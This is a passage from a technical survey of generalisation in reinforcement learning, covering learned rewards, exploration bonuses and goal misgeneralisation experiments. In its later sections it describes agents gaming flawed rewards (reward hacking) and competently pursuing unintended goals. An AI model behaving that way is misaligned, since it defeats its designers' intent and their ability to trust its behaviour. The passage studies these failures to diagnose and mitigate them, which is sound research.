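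This reward also helped agents unlike those it was trained with, including ones that had reversed controls, could move diagonally, or used Q-learning instead of an actor-critic method. Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward depends on changes in the state, not on the actions that caused them. A competing method that carried over a recurrent policy did better with the familiar controls but poorly with reversed ones. The agents with the learned reward had to train again after each change, so they showed fast learning rather than zero-shot generalisation.

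Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, treat the reward network as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives. They train it with PPO, so they don't need to differentiate through the policy's updates. They then used the learned reward to train new policies for a simulated robot arm, with 4,000 steps for each task. For reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button, the learned reward led to higher success rates than a detailed hand-designed one, and it worked as well with new positions as with those used to train it. After training on ten kinds of task, however, it was much less successful on five new kinds. A learned reward can therefore overfit to the kinds of task it was trained on, as a policy can to its training environments.

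### Rewards that suit only one learner

Hand-designed rewards can also overfit to the conditions they were designed under. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested 5,196 rewards on the Hungry-Thirsty grid. They ranked the rewards by how well a Q-learning agent did on the task with a discount factor of 0.99, then ranked them again with a discount factor of 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they compared pairs of learning algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to a total score of 232,055 with a variant of DQN and 107 with an actor-critic method.

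They then asked 30 people with RL experience to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the task. Of the 22 whose results allowed the comparison, 15 had tried but not chosen a reward that clearly outperformed their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose definition of overfitting, since someone who tried four rewards had nine chances to meet it. The rankings are stronger evidence, though they come from one small grid world.

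Many of the rewards also failed when the layout changed. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards had an optimal policy that solved the task, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both.

A rough calculation shows why distance matters for this reward. An agent at the food can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty. It then walks to the water, hungry and thirsty, and back, hungry but not thirsty. This cycle earns about 0.7 per step if the food and water are three steps apart, but only about 0.5 if they are nine steps apart. It earns even less if thirst returns during the nine-step walk back to the food, which happens 61% of the time. Staying at the water and drinking also earns about 0.5 per step, so in the larger layout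 the best policy is never to eat.

An automatic search could catch this error by including distant corners among its validation environments. The reward it found would still depend on the learner, because the optimal reward is defined for a particular learner A. One learned reward also worked with Q-learning, so a reward can carry over to another learner, but the low rank correlations suggest that designers should not count on it. Rajabpour and colleagues tested their cautious TORCS reward only with DDPG, so its best weight may differ for another algorithm. Chiang and colleagues settled the reward first and then tuned the network, but Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward and the other learning choices together.

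## Rewards for exploration

Exploration bonuses reward novelty rather than success at the task, but they could still help a policy in unseen environments in three ways, each of which needs its own evidence. A bonus may help the agent solve its training levels, which it must do before there is anything to generalise. Wider experience during training may also make the learned policy generalise better. Finally, the exploring behaviour itself may carry over, so that an agent that cannot solve a new level directly can at least search it.

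### Counts, prediction errors and novelty within an episode

The count-based bonus described earlier shrinks each time the agent returns to a state. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) defines it as $1/\sqrt{N(s')}$, where $N(s')$ is the number of visits to the new state $s'$ so far in training. An agent that observes images rarely sees exactly the same one twice, so almost every count would stay at 1. Kayal and colleagues therefore convert each image into a short string of plus and minus signs and count the strings instead. Similar images tend to produce the same string.

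Other bonuses reward prediction errors. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) uses

$$r_{\text{int}} = \lVert f(\phi(s), a) - \phi(s') \rVert^2$$

Here φ reduces a state to a set of features, and f predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. Another network learns to infer the agent's action from two successive sets of features. This trains φ to keep what the agent can affect and leave out things like drifting clouds. Random network distillation (RND) uses a simpler prediction target, the output of a network with fixed random weights. A second network learns to reproduce that output, and its error is usually large for unfamiliar observations.

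These bonuses shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its training levels. Within-episode novelty starts afresh each time. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, compare the current state $s_t$ with earlier states from the same episode:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k\text{NN}} \rVert$$

The state $s_t^{k\text{NN}}$ is the k-th most similar earlier state, and the distance is measured between shrunken versions of the two images. An agent that keeps moving to places unlike those it has already seen earns the most reward.

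Some methods combine both kinds of novelty. Never Give Up (NGU) multiplies novelty within the episode by an RND bonus. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, do something similar with counts:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}} \times \mathbf{1}[N_{\text{episode}} = 1]$$

The last factor is 1 on the first visit in an episode and 0 afterwards. The counts are for state-action pairs, but an example with rooms is easier to follow. Suppose an agent has entered a hall 99 times, a kitchen 24 times and a cellar 3 times. In a new episode, it visits the hall, the kitchen, the hall again and then the cellar.

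| Room | Visits in all training | Bonus from total count | Combined bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Kitchen | 25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hall | 101 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cellar | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both bonuses favour the cellar, but with the total count alone, the agent could also keep earning between 0.1 and 0.2 per step by walking back and forth between the hall and the kitchen, which earns nothing under the combined bonus.

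The best exploration bonus depends on what the agent observes. Kayal and colleagues compared four bonuses on MiniGrid. A count-based bonus worked best when the agent received the grid as a small array of symbols, but did much worse with colour images, mostly because it was hard to learn useful features from them. A bonus for choosing actions at random was less affected by the switch to images, though it was not always the best. Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), which rewards an agent for learning behaviours that a second network can tell apart, did not improve exploration.

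Kayal and colleagues also summarise two earlier comparisons of bonuses. One found that novelty within an episode matters more than novelty over all of training when levels are generated at random, as in MiniGrid. The other found the same when levels have little in common, but found that counts over all of training are effective when levels share a lot. All of these results concern how well agents explore while learning, so they support only the claim about solving training levels.

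### Explore-Go: wider experience in training

As a policy improves, it usually learns from a narrower range of states. An agent that has found the shortest route to the goal sees mostly the states along that route, so it may come to rely on accidental patterns in them.

Weltevrede and colleagues demonstrate this with a cross-shaped grid that has the goal at its centre. Each of the four training contexts has a different background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. On the direct routes to the goal, each colour always goes with the same action, so the policy can choose its action from the colour alone. Each arm has two cells, so these routes include only 8 of the 32 combinations of cell and colour. The agent can also step from the end of one arm to the end of the next. If it explores, it experiences all four arms against every colour, and a colour no longer always goes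 with the same action.

Over 100 seeds, ordinary PPO learned all four training contexts but often failed when the background changed to white, a colour it had not seen in training. A version of PPO that explored more widely did significantly better on the white background.

The additional states act as a kind of data augmentation, because they show the same position against different backgrounds. Ordinary image augmentation requires the designer to know which changes are harmless, whereas an exploring agent finds out in each state which actions lead to reward. But exploration can only reach states that exist in the training levels. The agent never sees a white background in training, so exploration can only help there by making the policy less dependent on colour.

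The method, Explore-Go, changes how each training episode begins:

1. Draw a number k at random between 0 and a maximum K.
2. Follow a separate exploration policy for k steps, ignoring the task reward.
3. Treat the state the agent has reached as the start of the episode, and clear the main policy's memory if it has one.
4. Let the main policy act until the episode ends, and train it only on this part.

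There is no exploration phase at test time.

The main policy does not learn from the exploration steps because the value estimates for the states they visit are often wrong. Suppose exploration takes the agent into a side room from which it could earn a reward of 1 in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the room's value is about 0.39. A network that has never been trained on leaving the room may estimate a value near 0, and algorithms such as DQN would then use that wrong estimate to compute targets for the states leading to the room. Explore-Go instead trains the policy to reach the goal starting from the room, which corrects the estimate.

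Weltevrede and colleagues tested Explore-Go on several tasks. They plot the results instead of listing scores.

| Task | Training contexts | Test contexts | Learner | Seeds | Effect on test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms, a MiniGrid task | 200 | 200 with new doorways and goals | DQN and PPO | 20 | Clear improvement with both |
| Finding a vest in a maze seen in first person (ViZDoom) | 4 goal positions | 14 goal positions | PPO with memory | 20 | Clear improvement |
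| Two control tasks, joint positions as input | 5 starting configurations | Full range | SAC | 30 | Slight, possibly due to chance |
| The same two tasks, images as input | 30 starting configurations | Full range | SAC with random cropping | 10 | Clear improvement on one task |

The exploration steps count towards the training budget in the comparisons, so the main policy improved despite learning from less data. In Four Rooms, K was 50 and episodes lasted at most 100 steps. Setting K to 25 or 100 gave similar results.

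More exploration did not always lead to better generalisation. When Weltevrede and colleagues increased the weight of DQN's exploration bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, DQN explored more of Four Rooms but generalised less well than Explore-Go. A version of DQN in which 50 parallel workers explored to different degrees throughout training also generalised less well than Explore-Go. It visited more combinations of states and actions, but its value estimates were less accurate. When Explore-Go's main policy was also trained on the exploration steps, its value estimates and test return got worse.

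These results are consistent with the idea that wide experience helps most when the value estimates are accurate, but Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not fully isolate that effect. The version with parallel workers was only one component of an earlier method, so the comparison does not show that Explore-Go is better than the full method. Most of the tasks also involve reaching a particular place or position. The experiments are good evidence that exploration helps a policy learn more from a few levels, but they do not test generalisation out of distribution, because the training and test contexts come from the same distribution.

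### Why an unseen level is partly hidden

Explore-Go stops exploring when training ends, but an agent may also need to explore the test level. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can be true even when the agent observes the full state. After training on a limited number of levels, the agent cannot be sure how a new one works, because several possibilities fit its experience. Part of the state is therefore, in effect, hidden from it.

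They call the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP, a partially observable MDP whose hidden part is what the agent has not yet learned. Let D be the agent's training experience and P(M | D) the probability that the new level is M, given that experience. At the start of each episode, the environment draws M from this distribution and does not reveal it. A policy's expected return is

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J(\pi; M)\right]$$

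If the training and test levels come from the same prior distribution, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time. The policy that solves the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best on average in unseen levels, and it may behave quite differently from the policy that is best in the training levels.

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The correct door leads to a reward of 1, and the wrong one ends the episode with a reward of 0. The agent can first look through a window, which reveals the correct door but reduces its reward by 0.1. It has memorised the answer in every training level. In a new level, its best guess is right 60% of the time.

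| Policy | Return in training levels | Expected return in a new level |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a door at once | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Looks through the window first | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Once an agent has learned which door is correct in each training level, looking around first takes time without improving its choice. Training therefore favours a policy that opens a door immediately, and more training on the same levels only strengthens this tendency.

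Even if the agent can't gather information, it may need to hedge. Ghosh and colleagues use a task in which the agent sees an image and guesses its label repeatedly until the guess is correct. On training images, the best policy always gives the label it has learned. Suppose a new image has a 0.64 probability of being label A and a 0.36 probability of being label B. A policy that always guesses A never finishes in 36% of such cases.

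A policy without memory does better by choosing at random. If it guesses label y with probability $\pi_y$ and y is correct, it needs $1/\pi_y$ guesses on average. With $p_y$ as the probability that y is correct, the expected number of guesses is

$$\sum_y \frac{p_y}{\pi_y}$$

The average number of guesses is smallest when $\pi_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. In the example, the square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the policy should guess A with probability 0.57 and B with probability 0.43. It then needs 1.96 guesses on average. A policy that remembers its last guess can try A first and then B, which takes 1.36 guesses on average.

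In ordinary image classification, a model guesses only once and the most probable label is always the best choice, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can repeat the same mistake until the episode ends.

Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains several policies on separate subsets of the levels and encourages them to agree. Where they still disagree, the combined policy in effect chooses between their actions at random. This hedges between the policies, but it is a slow way to search a maze.

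### ExpGen: exploring when the policies disagree

Zisselman and colleagues replace these random choices with a policy trained to explore. Their method, ExpGen, trains two kinds of policy on the same 200 Procgen levels. One is a recurrent policy that earns only the within-episode novelty bonus. This encourages it to spread its time evenly over the states in a level, or in other words to maximise the entropy of its state visits. The others are ten policies without memory, which train separately on the task reward. At each step of a test level, the agent does the following:

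1. Ask all ten policies for an action.
2. If enough of them agree, take that action.
3. Otherwise, follow the exploring policy for a random number of steps, usually only a few, and then ask again.

The required number is six of the ten in Maze and eight in Heist. The random number of steps prevents a loop in which the exploring policy moves the agent one way and the other policies immediately move it back.

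Exploring behaviour turned out to generalise unusually well. Zisselman and colleagues express the generalisation gap as a percentage of the training score:

| Trained on | Maze | Jumper | Miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | 1.7% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Task reward | 38.8% | 27.5% | 13.1% |

The exact gap for exploring in Maze is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 7.7% for the same setting. It also depends on which earlier state the bonus uses for comparison, and other choices give gaps of 13% to 20%. All of these are well below 38.8%, although percentages of two different scores are only roughly comparable.

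They suggest that a policy trained only to explore cannot memorise where the reward is, because its training doesn't include that information. In Maze, a good way to explore is to follow the wall, the same strategy that works at any size in Karel. The exploring policy earned over 90% of the novelty bonus earned by a hand-written wall-follower.

#### Maze and Heist

In Maze, the agent has to find a goal. In Heist, it also has to collect keys to open locks. The scores are out of 10, and 8.3 in Maze means success in 83% of levels. Each cell gives the training score and then the test score, averaged over ten runs.

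| Method | Maze | Heist |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 → 5.6 | 6.1 → 2.4 |
| DrAC with automatic choice of augmentation | 8.5 → 6.3 | 6.2 → 3.5 |
| IDAAC | 6.4 → 5.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 |
| LEEP | 9.4 → 6.6 | 7.1 → 4.5 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 → 8.3 | 9.4 → 7.4 |

IDAAC is a leading method for making policies ignore features that differ between levels but don't affect the task. DrAC also aims for this invariance. In Maze and Heist, it hardly helps. On the standard Procgen scale, trivial performance is 5 in Maze and 3.5 in Heist, and IDAAC scores barely above 5 in Maze and exactly 3.5 in Heist.

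Invariance fails here because a policy needs the arrangement of the walls to solve a maze, but can also use it to recognise that maze and recall a memorised route. Zisselman and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the agent saw only its own position, with the walls and goal hidden, so nothing in the image could distract it. They trained a recurrent policy on 128 such mazes, and it solved 85% of them, apparently by bumping into walls until it recognised the maze. On new mazes, it did no better than a random policy.

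Other experiments show that ExpGen's gain in Maze comes mainly from the exploring policy. When random actions replaced that policy, the test score fell to 6.2, slightly below LEEP's. A single policy trained on a weighted sum of the task reward and novelty bonus improved on PPO for some settings but never matched ExpGen. Doubling training from 25 to 50 million steps did not close the gap either, with PPO scoring 5.8 and ExpGen still scoring 8.3.

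This is good evidence that exploring behaviour can itself generalise. However, in Heist, ExpGen also helped the agent solve levels it had already practised, raising the training score from 6.1 to 9.4, so part of the gain there has a different cause. The required number of agreeing policies varied by game, and Zisselman and colleagues do not describe a separate set of levels for choosing it, so the test scores may be slightly optimistic. The lead in both games is probably too large to be explained this way.

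#### Where exploring doesn't help

ExpGen is much less useful in games where the difficulty is mainly visual. In BigFish, where the agent eats smaller fish whose appearance varies between levels, ExpGen scored 6.0 and IDAAC scored 18.5. Replacing PPO with IDAAC inside ExpGen raised its BigFish score to 18.5 and kept most of its advantage in Maze (7.8) and Heist (7.2). ExpGen scored slightly lower than plain PPO in Leaper, and none of the methods did well in Dodgeball.

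Exploring a maze also carries little risk, because a wrong turn only wastes time. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploration at test time could be disastrous where a single wrong action does serious harm. In the TORCS experiments, the car needed to avoid exploring on an unfamiliar track, because a car that tries different ways of taking a sharp bend will probably crash. ExpGen also requires training eleven networks instead of one.

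### World models built from exploration

An agent can also use exploration to learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions. It can then train a policy inside the world model without acting in the real environment. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compared 24 bonuses by the quality of the world models they led to. All the agents used versions of DreamerV3.

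Each agent explored using only its bonus. A separate network learned to predict task rewards from the same experience, but did not influence where the agent went. Keller and colleagues then trained a policy for the task inside the world model and tested it without further practice. They call this zero-shot, but only the goal is new to the policy. The environment stays the same, so the results do not show how the policy would handle a change in appearance, layout or dynamics.

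Exploration bonuses can be grouped into three families. Curiosity bonuses reward the agent for prediction errors or uncertainty, entropy bonuses for visiting rarely visited states, and competency bonuses for having distinguishable effects on its surroundings. Curiosity bonuses did best overall. On 25 simulated control tasks with joint positions as input, three bonuses tied for best: Never Give Up (NGU) and two measures of disagreement among several prediction networks. Many of the agents performed as well as one trained on the task reward from the start.

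Craftax was much harder. In this game, the agent sees only images as it gathers materials and crafts tools. The best agent reached 51% of the return of an agent trained on the task. Many entropy and competency bonuses were no better than random exploration.

It is less clear which bonus transferred best zero-shot in Craftax. According to the abstract, NGU did best in visual tasks that combine several skills, but in the detailed results, plain prediction error stands out in Craftax. NGU's advantage is clearer when the agent could practise the task after exploring. After 500,000 further steps, the agent that had explored with NGU scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

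Across nine settings, the average gain from exploring first was 23.8% for NGU, 20.1% for RND alone, 19.8% for disagreement between networks, 17.7% for plain prediction error and 12.8% for ICM. More elaborate bonuses were not consistently better, although adding within-episode novelty to RND, as NGU does, helped. Keller and colleagues suggest that remembering what has already happened in an episode is particularly useful in Craftax, where the agent must combine materials gathered over a long period.

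The experience an agent collects can also be useful for more than one goal. In one test, agents explored an environment designed for teaching a simulated two-legged body to stand. Keller and colleagues then used the agents' world models to train policies for walking and running. Curiosity-driven agents generally provided the best starting point. The test doesn't show whether the world models would still be accurate for a heavier body or a slippery floor, because the body and physics were the same for all three goals.

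### Earning a bonus without learning about the world

A bonus can also lead an agent away from useful information. Viteri and colleagues analysed a machine whose alarm may ring once after an unknown delay or never ring at all. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then goes blank. Playing keeps the display on, and it shows digits in a random colour that depend on which button the agent presses. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, so playing with it reveals nothing new. The agent can hear the alarm in either case.

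A count-based bonus favours playing. There are four possible observations, and displays alternate with reports from the alarm. Suppose the alarm stays silent for 64 observations after startup. An agent that inspected sees the same blank observation 64 times, for a total bonus of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \cdots + \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \approx 14.6$$

An agent that plays can see that observation 32 times and two others about 16 times each, for a total bonus of about 23.3. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the bonus is summed over 64 or more steps, every policy that maximises it skips the inspection.

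The same happens with a bonus for observations the agent considered improbable. The colour of the display remains unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the agent keeps earning the bonus even though there is nothing left to learn. A bonus for information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the world, favours inspection over any finite number of steps.

Rewarding changes in an agent's beliefs does not always lead it to learn the most. In another example, four unknown bits describe 16 equally likely worlds. The agent can choose an option that reveals all four bits at once or one that reveals three of them one at a time. If the bonus is the total absolute change in the probabilities, the agent earns 15/16 + 15 × 1/16, or 1.875, for the first option. It earns 1 for each bit in the second, or 3 in total, so it prefers the option that teaches it less. Information gain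 ranks the options correctly, at 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

These proofs concern policies that maximise each bonus exactly, in environments designed to separate bonuses from useful information, so they do not show that trained agents usually make such mistakes. In Keller and colleagues' experiments, rewarding prediction error led to useful world models, perhaps because the movements of a simulated body become predictable with practice, unlike the colours on the display. Disagreement between networks should be less vulnerable to randomness, because networks that have seen enough random colours all learn to predict the same average. Rewarding disagreement did only slightly better than rewarding prediction error across the nine settings, which suggests that randomness was not a major problem in them.

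ExpGen's bonus could have this weakness too, because it rewards differences between images. If one wall of a maze had a screen showing constantly changing pictures, an agent could earn a high bonus by standing in front of it instead of searching for the goal. The Procgen mazes contain no such distractions, so ExpGen's results there do not show how well it would perform with them.

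## Training rewards that fit more than one goal

A policy can cope with the walls, gaps and enemies of a new level and still go to the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The policy stays competent in the unseen environment but pursues a different goal from the intended one. Training didn't reveal the mistake because both goals earned the same reward there. For example, a robot might walk to a red mat instead of the exit.

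The networks that crashed on new TORCS tracks failed differently, because they could no longer drive competently. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalisation. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse states than an incompetent one.

A policy can misgeneralise its goal even when the training reward is entirely correct. It then scores poorly in a new environment on the same reward it was trained on. This differs from reward hacking, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as an agent scoring well on a flawed reward and poorly on the true one.

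Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. For a path h through the environment, they compare two probabilities. One, $p_{\text{agent}}(h)$, averages over possible goals the chance that an agent pursuing that goal would take the path. The other, $p_{\text{device}}(h)$, averages over fixed rules for reacting to observations. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

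$$p_{\text{agent}}(h) > p_{\text{device}}(h)$$

Langosco and colleagues tried the test on scripted paths in a 20×20 grid. When the paths led to the goal's old position, the goal-directed explanation was about eight million times more probable than the one based on fixed rules. When the paths mostly wandered at random, the test gave only a 7% probability that they were goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and in their larger experiments the researchers only watched where the agent went. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also points out that they never formally define "low reward".

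### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO policies on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 of them, greatly reduced this behaviour, and moving it more often reduced it further. Agents trained without any moved coins missed the coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, which they could collect only by accident, so they were not ignoring the coin entirely.

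"Run to the right" and "reach the wall" both describe this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to tell them apart. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to the position just before the wall. In a separate check on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. The part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall instead of the coin, even though both were trained on the same reward.

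Three maze experiments show other ways that goals can come apart:

- The cheese was always in the upper right corner in training. When it moved, the agent still went to the corner. Placing the cheese anywhere within a small region around the corner during training did not fix this, and the agent relied on location until the region was quite large.
- The agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, which left out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.
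- The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

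In the keys experiment, the goals of collecting keys and opening chests never matched exactly. Keys are only a means of opening chests, but collecting them reliably leads to reward when they are scarce.

A policy can also learn more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a policy that went to the cheese in some mazes and to the cheese's usual corner in others. Three distances, including the distance between the corner and the cheese, predicted where it would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

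### Why training cannot separate the goals

Suppose a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese that lies on a dish in every training level. One designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and another gives 1 for reaching the dish.

| Level | Reward for reaching the cheese | Reward for reaching the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Training: cheese on the dish | 1 under the first designer's reward | 1 under the second designer's reward |
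| Test: cheese and dish apart | 1 under the first, 0 under the second | 0 under the first, 1 under the second |

The two rewards give the same total for any given path through a training level. If both designers start with the same seed, the algorithm makes the same updates and produces a network with the same weights, however long they train on these levels. When the objects are apart, which one the mouse goes to depends on how the observation represents them and on what the network learns most easily.

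The observation can determine which goal the policy learns. For example, a network might estimate the value of a cell by adding up weighted inputs, with one input for the cheese and six identical inputs for the dish. The correct value is 1 when both are present. Gradient descent from zero gives all seven inputs a weight of 1/7. In the test, the network therefore values a cell with only the cheese at 1/7 and a cell with only the dish at 6/7, so the mouse goes to the dish.

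*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of this experiment with a convolutional network. When one input channel showed the dish, every training method was fairly robust, even if the cheese and dish were rarely apart in training. Adding redundant channels for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to produce the wrong goal. The extra channels contained no new information, so their effect must have come from how the network learns.

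#### Colour, shape and the random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and found that a general preference for colour over shape does not fully explain why the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line. In the original experiment, shrinking the image for the network made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this difference and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed.

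Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Yellow consists of red and green light, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour channel. An agent that relies on the red channel cannot see a green line, so it goes to the gem and appears to prefer colour. If it relies on the green channel, it can see both objects and can choose the line, which looks like a preference for shape. The choice of channel is arbitrary and can change with the random seed.

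This accounts for only part of the behaviour. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between a gem and a red line. There were also rare exceptions. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Preferences across 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history can predict which goals it will pursue. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object in an 8×8 maze. The object was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. Twelve agents each trained on one object. Ninety-six copies of these agents then trained on a second object, bringing the total to 108 agents.

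For the test, Brown and Young added green objects and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent for 100 episodes with every pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

The preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using the Elo system, which ranks chess players. The system assumes that if an agent picks A twice as often as B, and B three times as often as C, it picks A six times as often as C. They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in an average of 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The average covers a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

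The 89.7% figure shows that once an agent has made some choices, they can be used to predict its other choices. It does not measure how well the agent's choices can be predicted from training alone.

Three patterns stood out in the main group of 108 agents. Shape usually guided choices more than colour. Crosses were the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the walls, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, though one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects. Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to most other objects. A familiar feature could also limit how much an agent learned to value a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more but learned to value crosses much less than an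 agent that had started with the red cross.

### Latent policy gradients

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young simulate how an agent's preferences change during training. They replace its 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w. An object's features form a list φ of ones and zeros, and its value is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

The matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects another. With only the goal in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching it is $\sigma(v) = 1/(1 + e^{-v})$. Training raises a simplified objective,

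$$J = \sigma(v) + \tau\, H(\sigma(v))$$

where H measures how random the outcome is and τ sets the weight on randomness. The gradient is

$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v))\,S^\top \phi$$

The updates stop when v reaches 1/τ. Only features of the current goal change the direction of w, and together they make up the remaining difference between v and 1/τ.

For example, suppose the target is 4, shapes gain value three times as fast as colours, and features don't interact. Training on a red cross then gives red a value of 1 and the cross a value of 3. The table compares two choices for the second goal.

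| Training history | Red | Cross | Blue | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross, then blue ring | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.75 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |

The second stage does not lower the value of the cross, so the early goal persists. In the last row, the red ring starts with a value of 1 because it is red, leaving only 3 units to learn. Red gains 0.75 and the ring gains 2.25, less than the 3 it would have gained without the earlier training. Reversing the two stages would leave the ring with 3 and the cross with 2.25, so the order of training matters when goals share a feature.

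Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 settings to all 298 agents. They measured the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for perfect predictions.

| Method | Error | Preferred object correct |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 79.0% |
| Same, ignoring the order of training | 0.153 | 78.6% |
| Same, using only the last goal | 0.204 | 71.7% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | Not applicable |

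The accuracy column leaves out episodes where the agent reached neither object. When those are included, the method's accuracy is 87.7%. No method that adds up separate values for features could get the error below 0.125 on these data, so this one achieves about 89% of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. The error rose only to 0.153 for training histories that were not used in the fitting. When Brown and Young fitted the settings to agents with one training stage, the error for agents with two stages was 0.185, about half that of equal probabilities.

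Ignoring the order of training hardly made the predictions worse, so order effects are real but account for little of the overall variation. The method also has to learn S from the behaviour of similar agents, and it may need refitting for another network or task. Brown and Young used one type of network, one algorithm and one seed for each training history. The seed strongly affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, so a prediction for a single agent deserves less confidence than the average patterns. The preference for shape is not a general rule either, since diamonds have less influence than red or blue in the fitted model. Red and blue each use a separate channel, so Brown and Young's mazes also avoid the ambiguity of yellow.

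### Training on the levels with the most regret

Even when some training levels do separate the intended goal from its substitute, there may be too few of them to matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the levels on which the policy falls furthest short. The shortfall is called regret:

$$G(\pi; c) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; c) - J(\pi; c)$$

Here J is the expected return in level c under the intended reward, and $G(\pi; D)$ is the average regret over a distribution of levels D. Ordinary training maximises average return on a fixed distribution, whereas minimax regret training aims to minimise a policy's regret on whichever distribution is worst for that policy.

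A level is revealing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal scores more than C below the best possible return on the intended goal. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the test levels are revealing. In the remaining levels, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended one. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy within ε of the best possible result.

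The first theorem concerns ordinary training. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal in the test environments and satisfies both

$$J(\pi; D_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; D_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

$$J(\pi; D_{\text{test}}) < \max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; D_{\text{test}}) - \beta C$$

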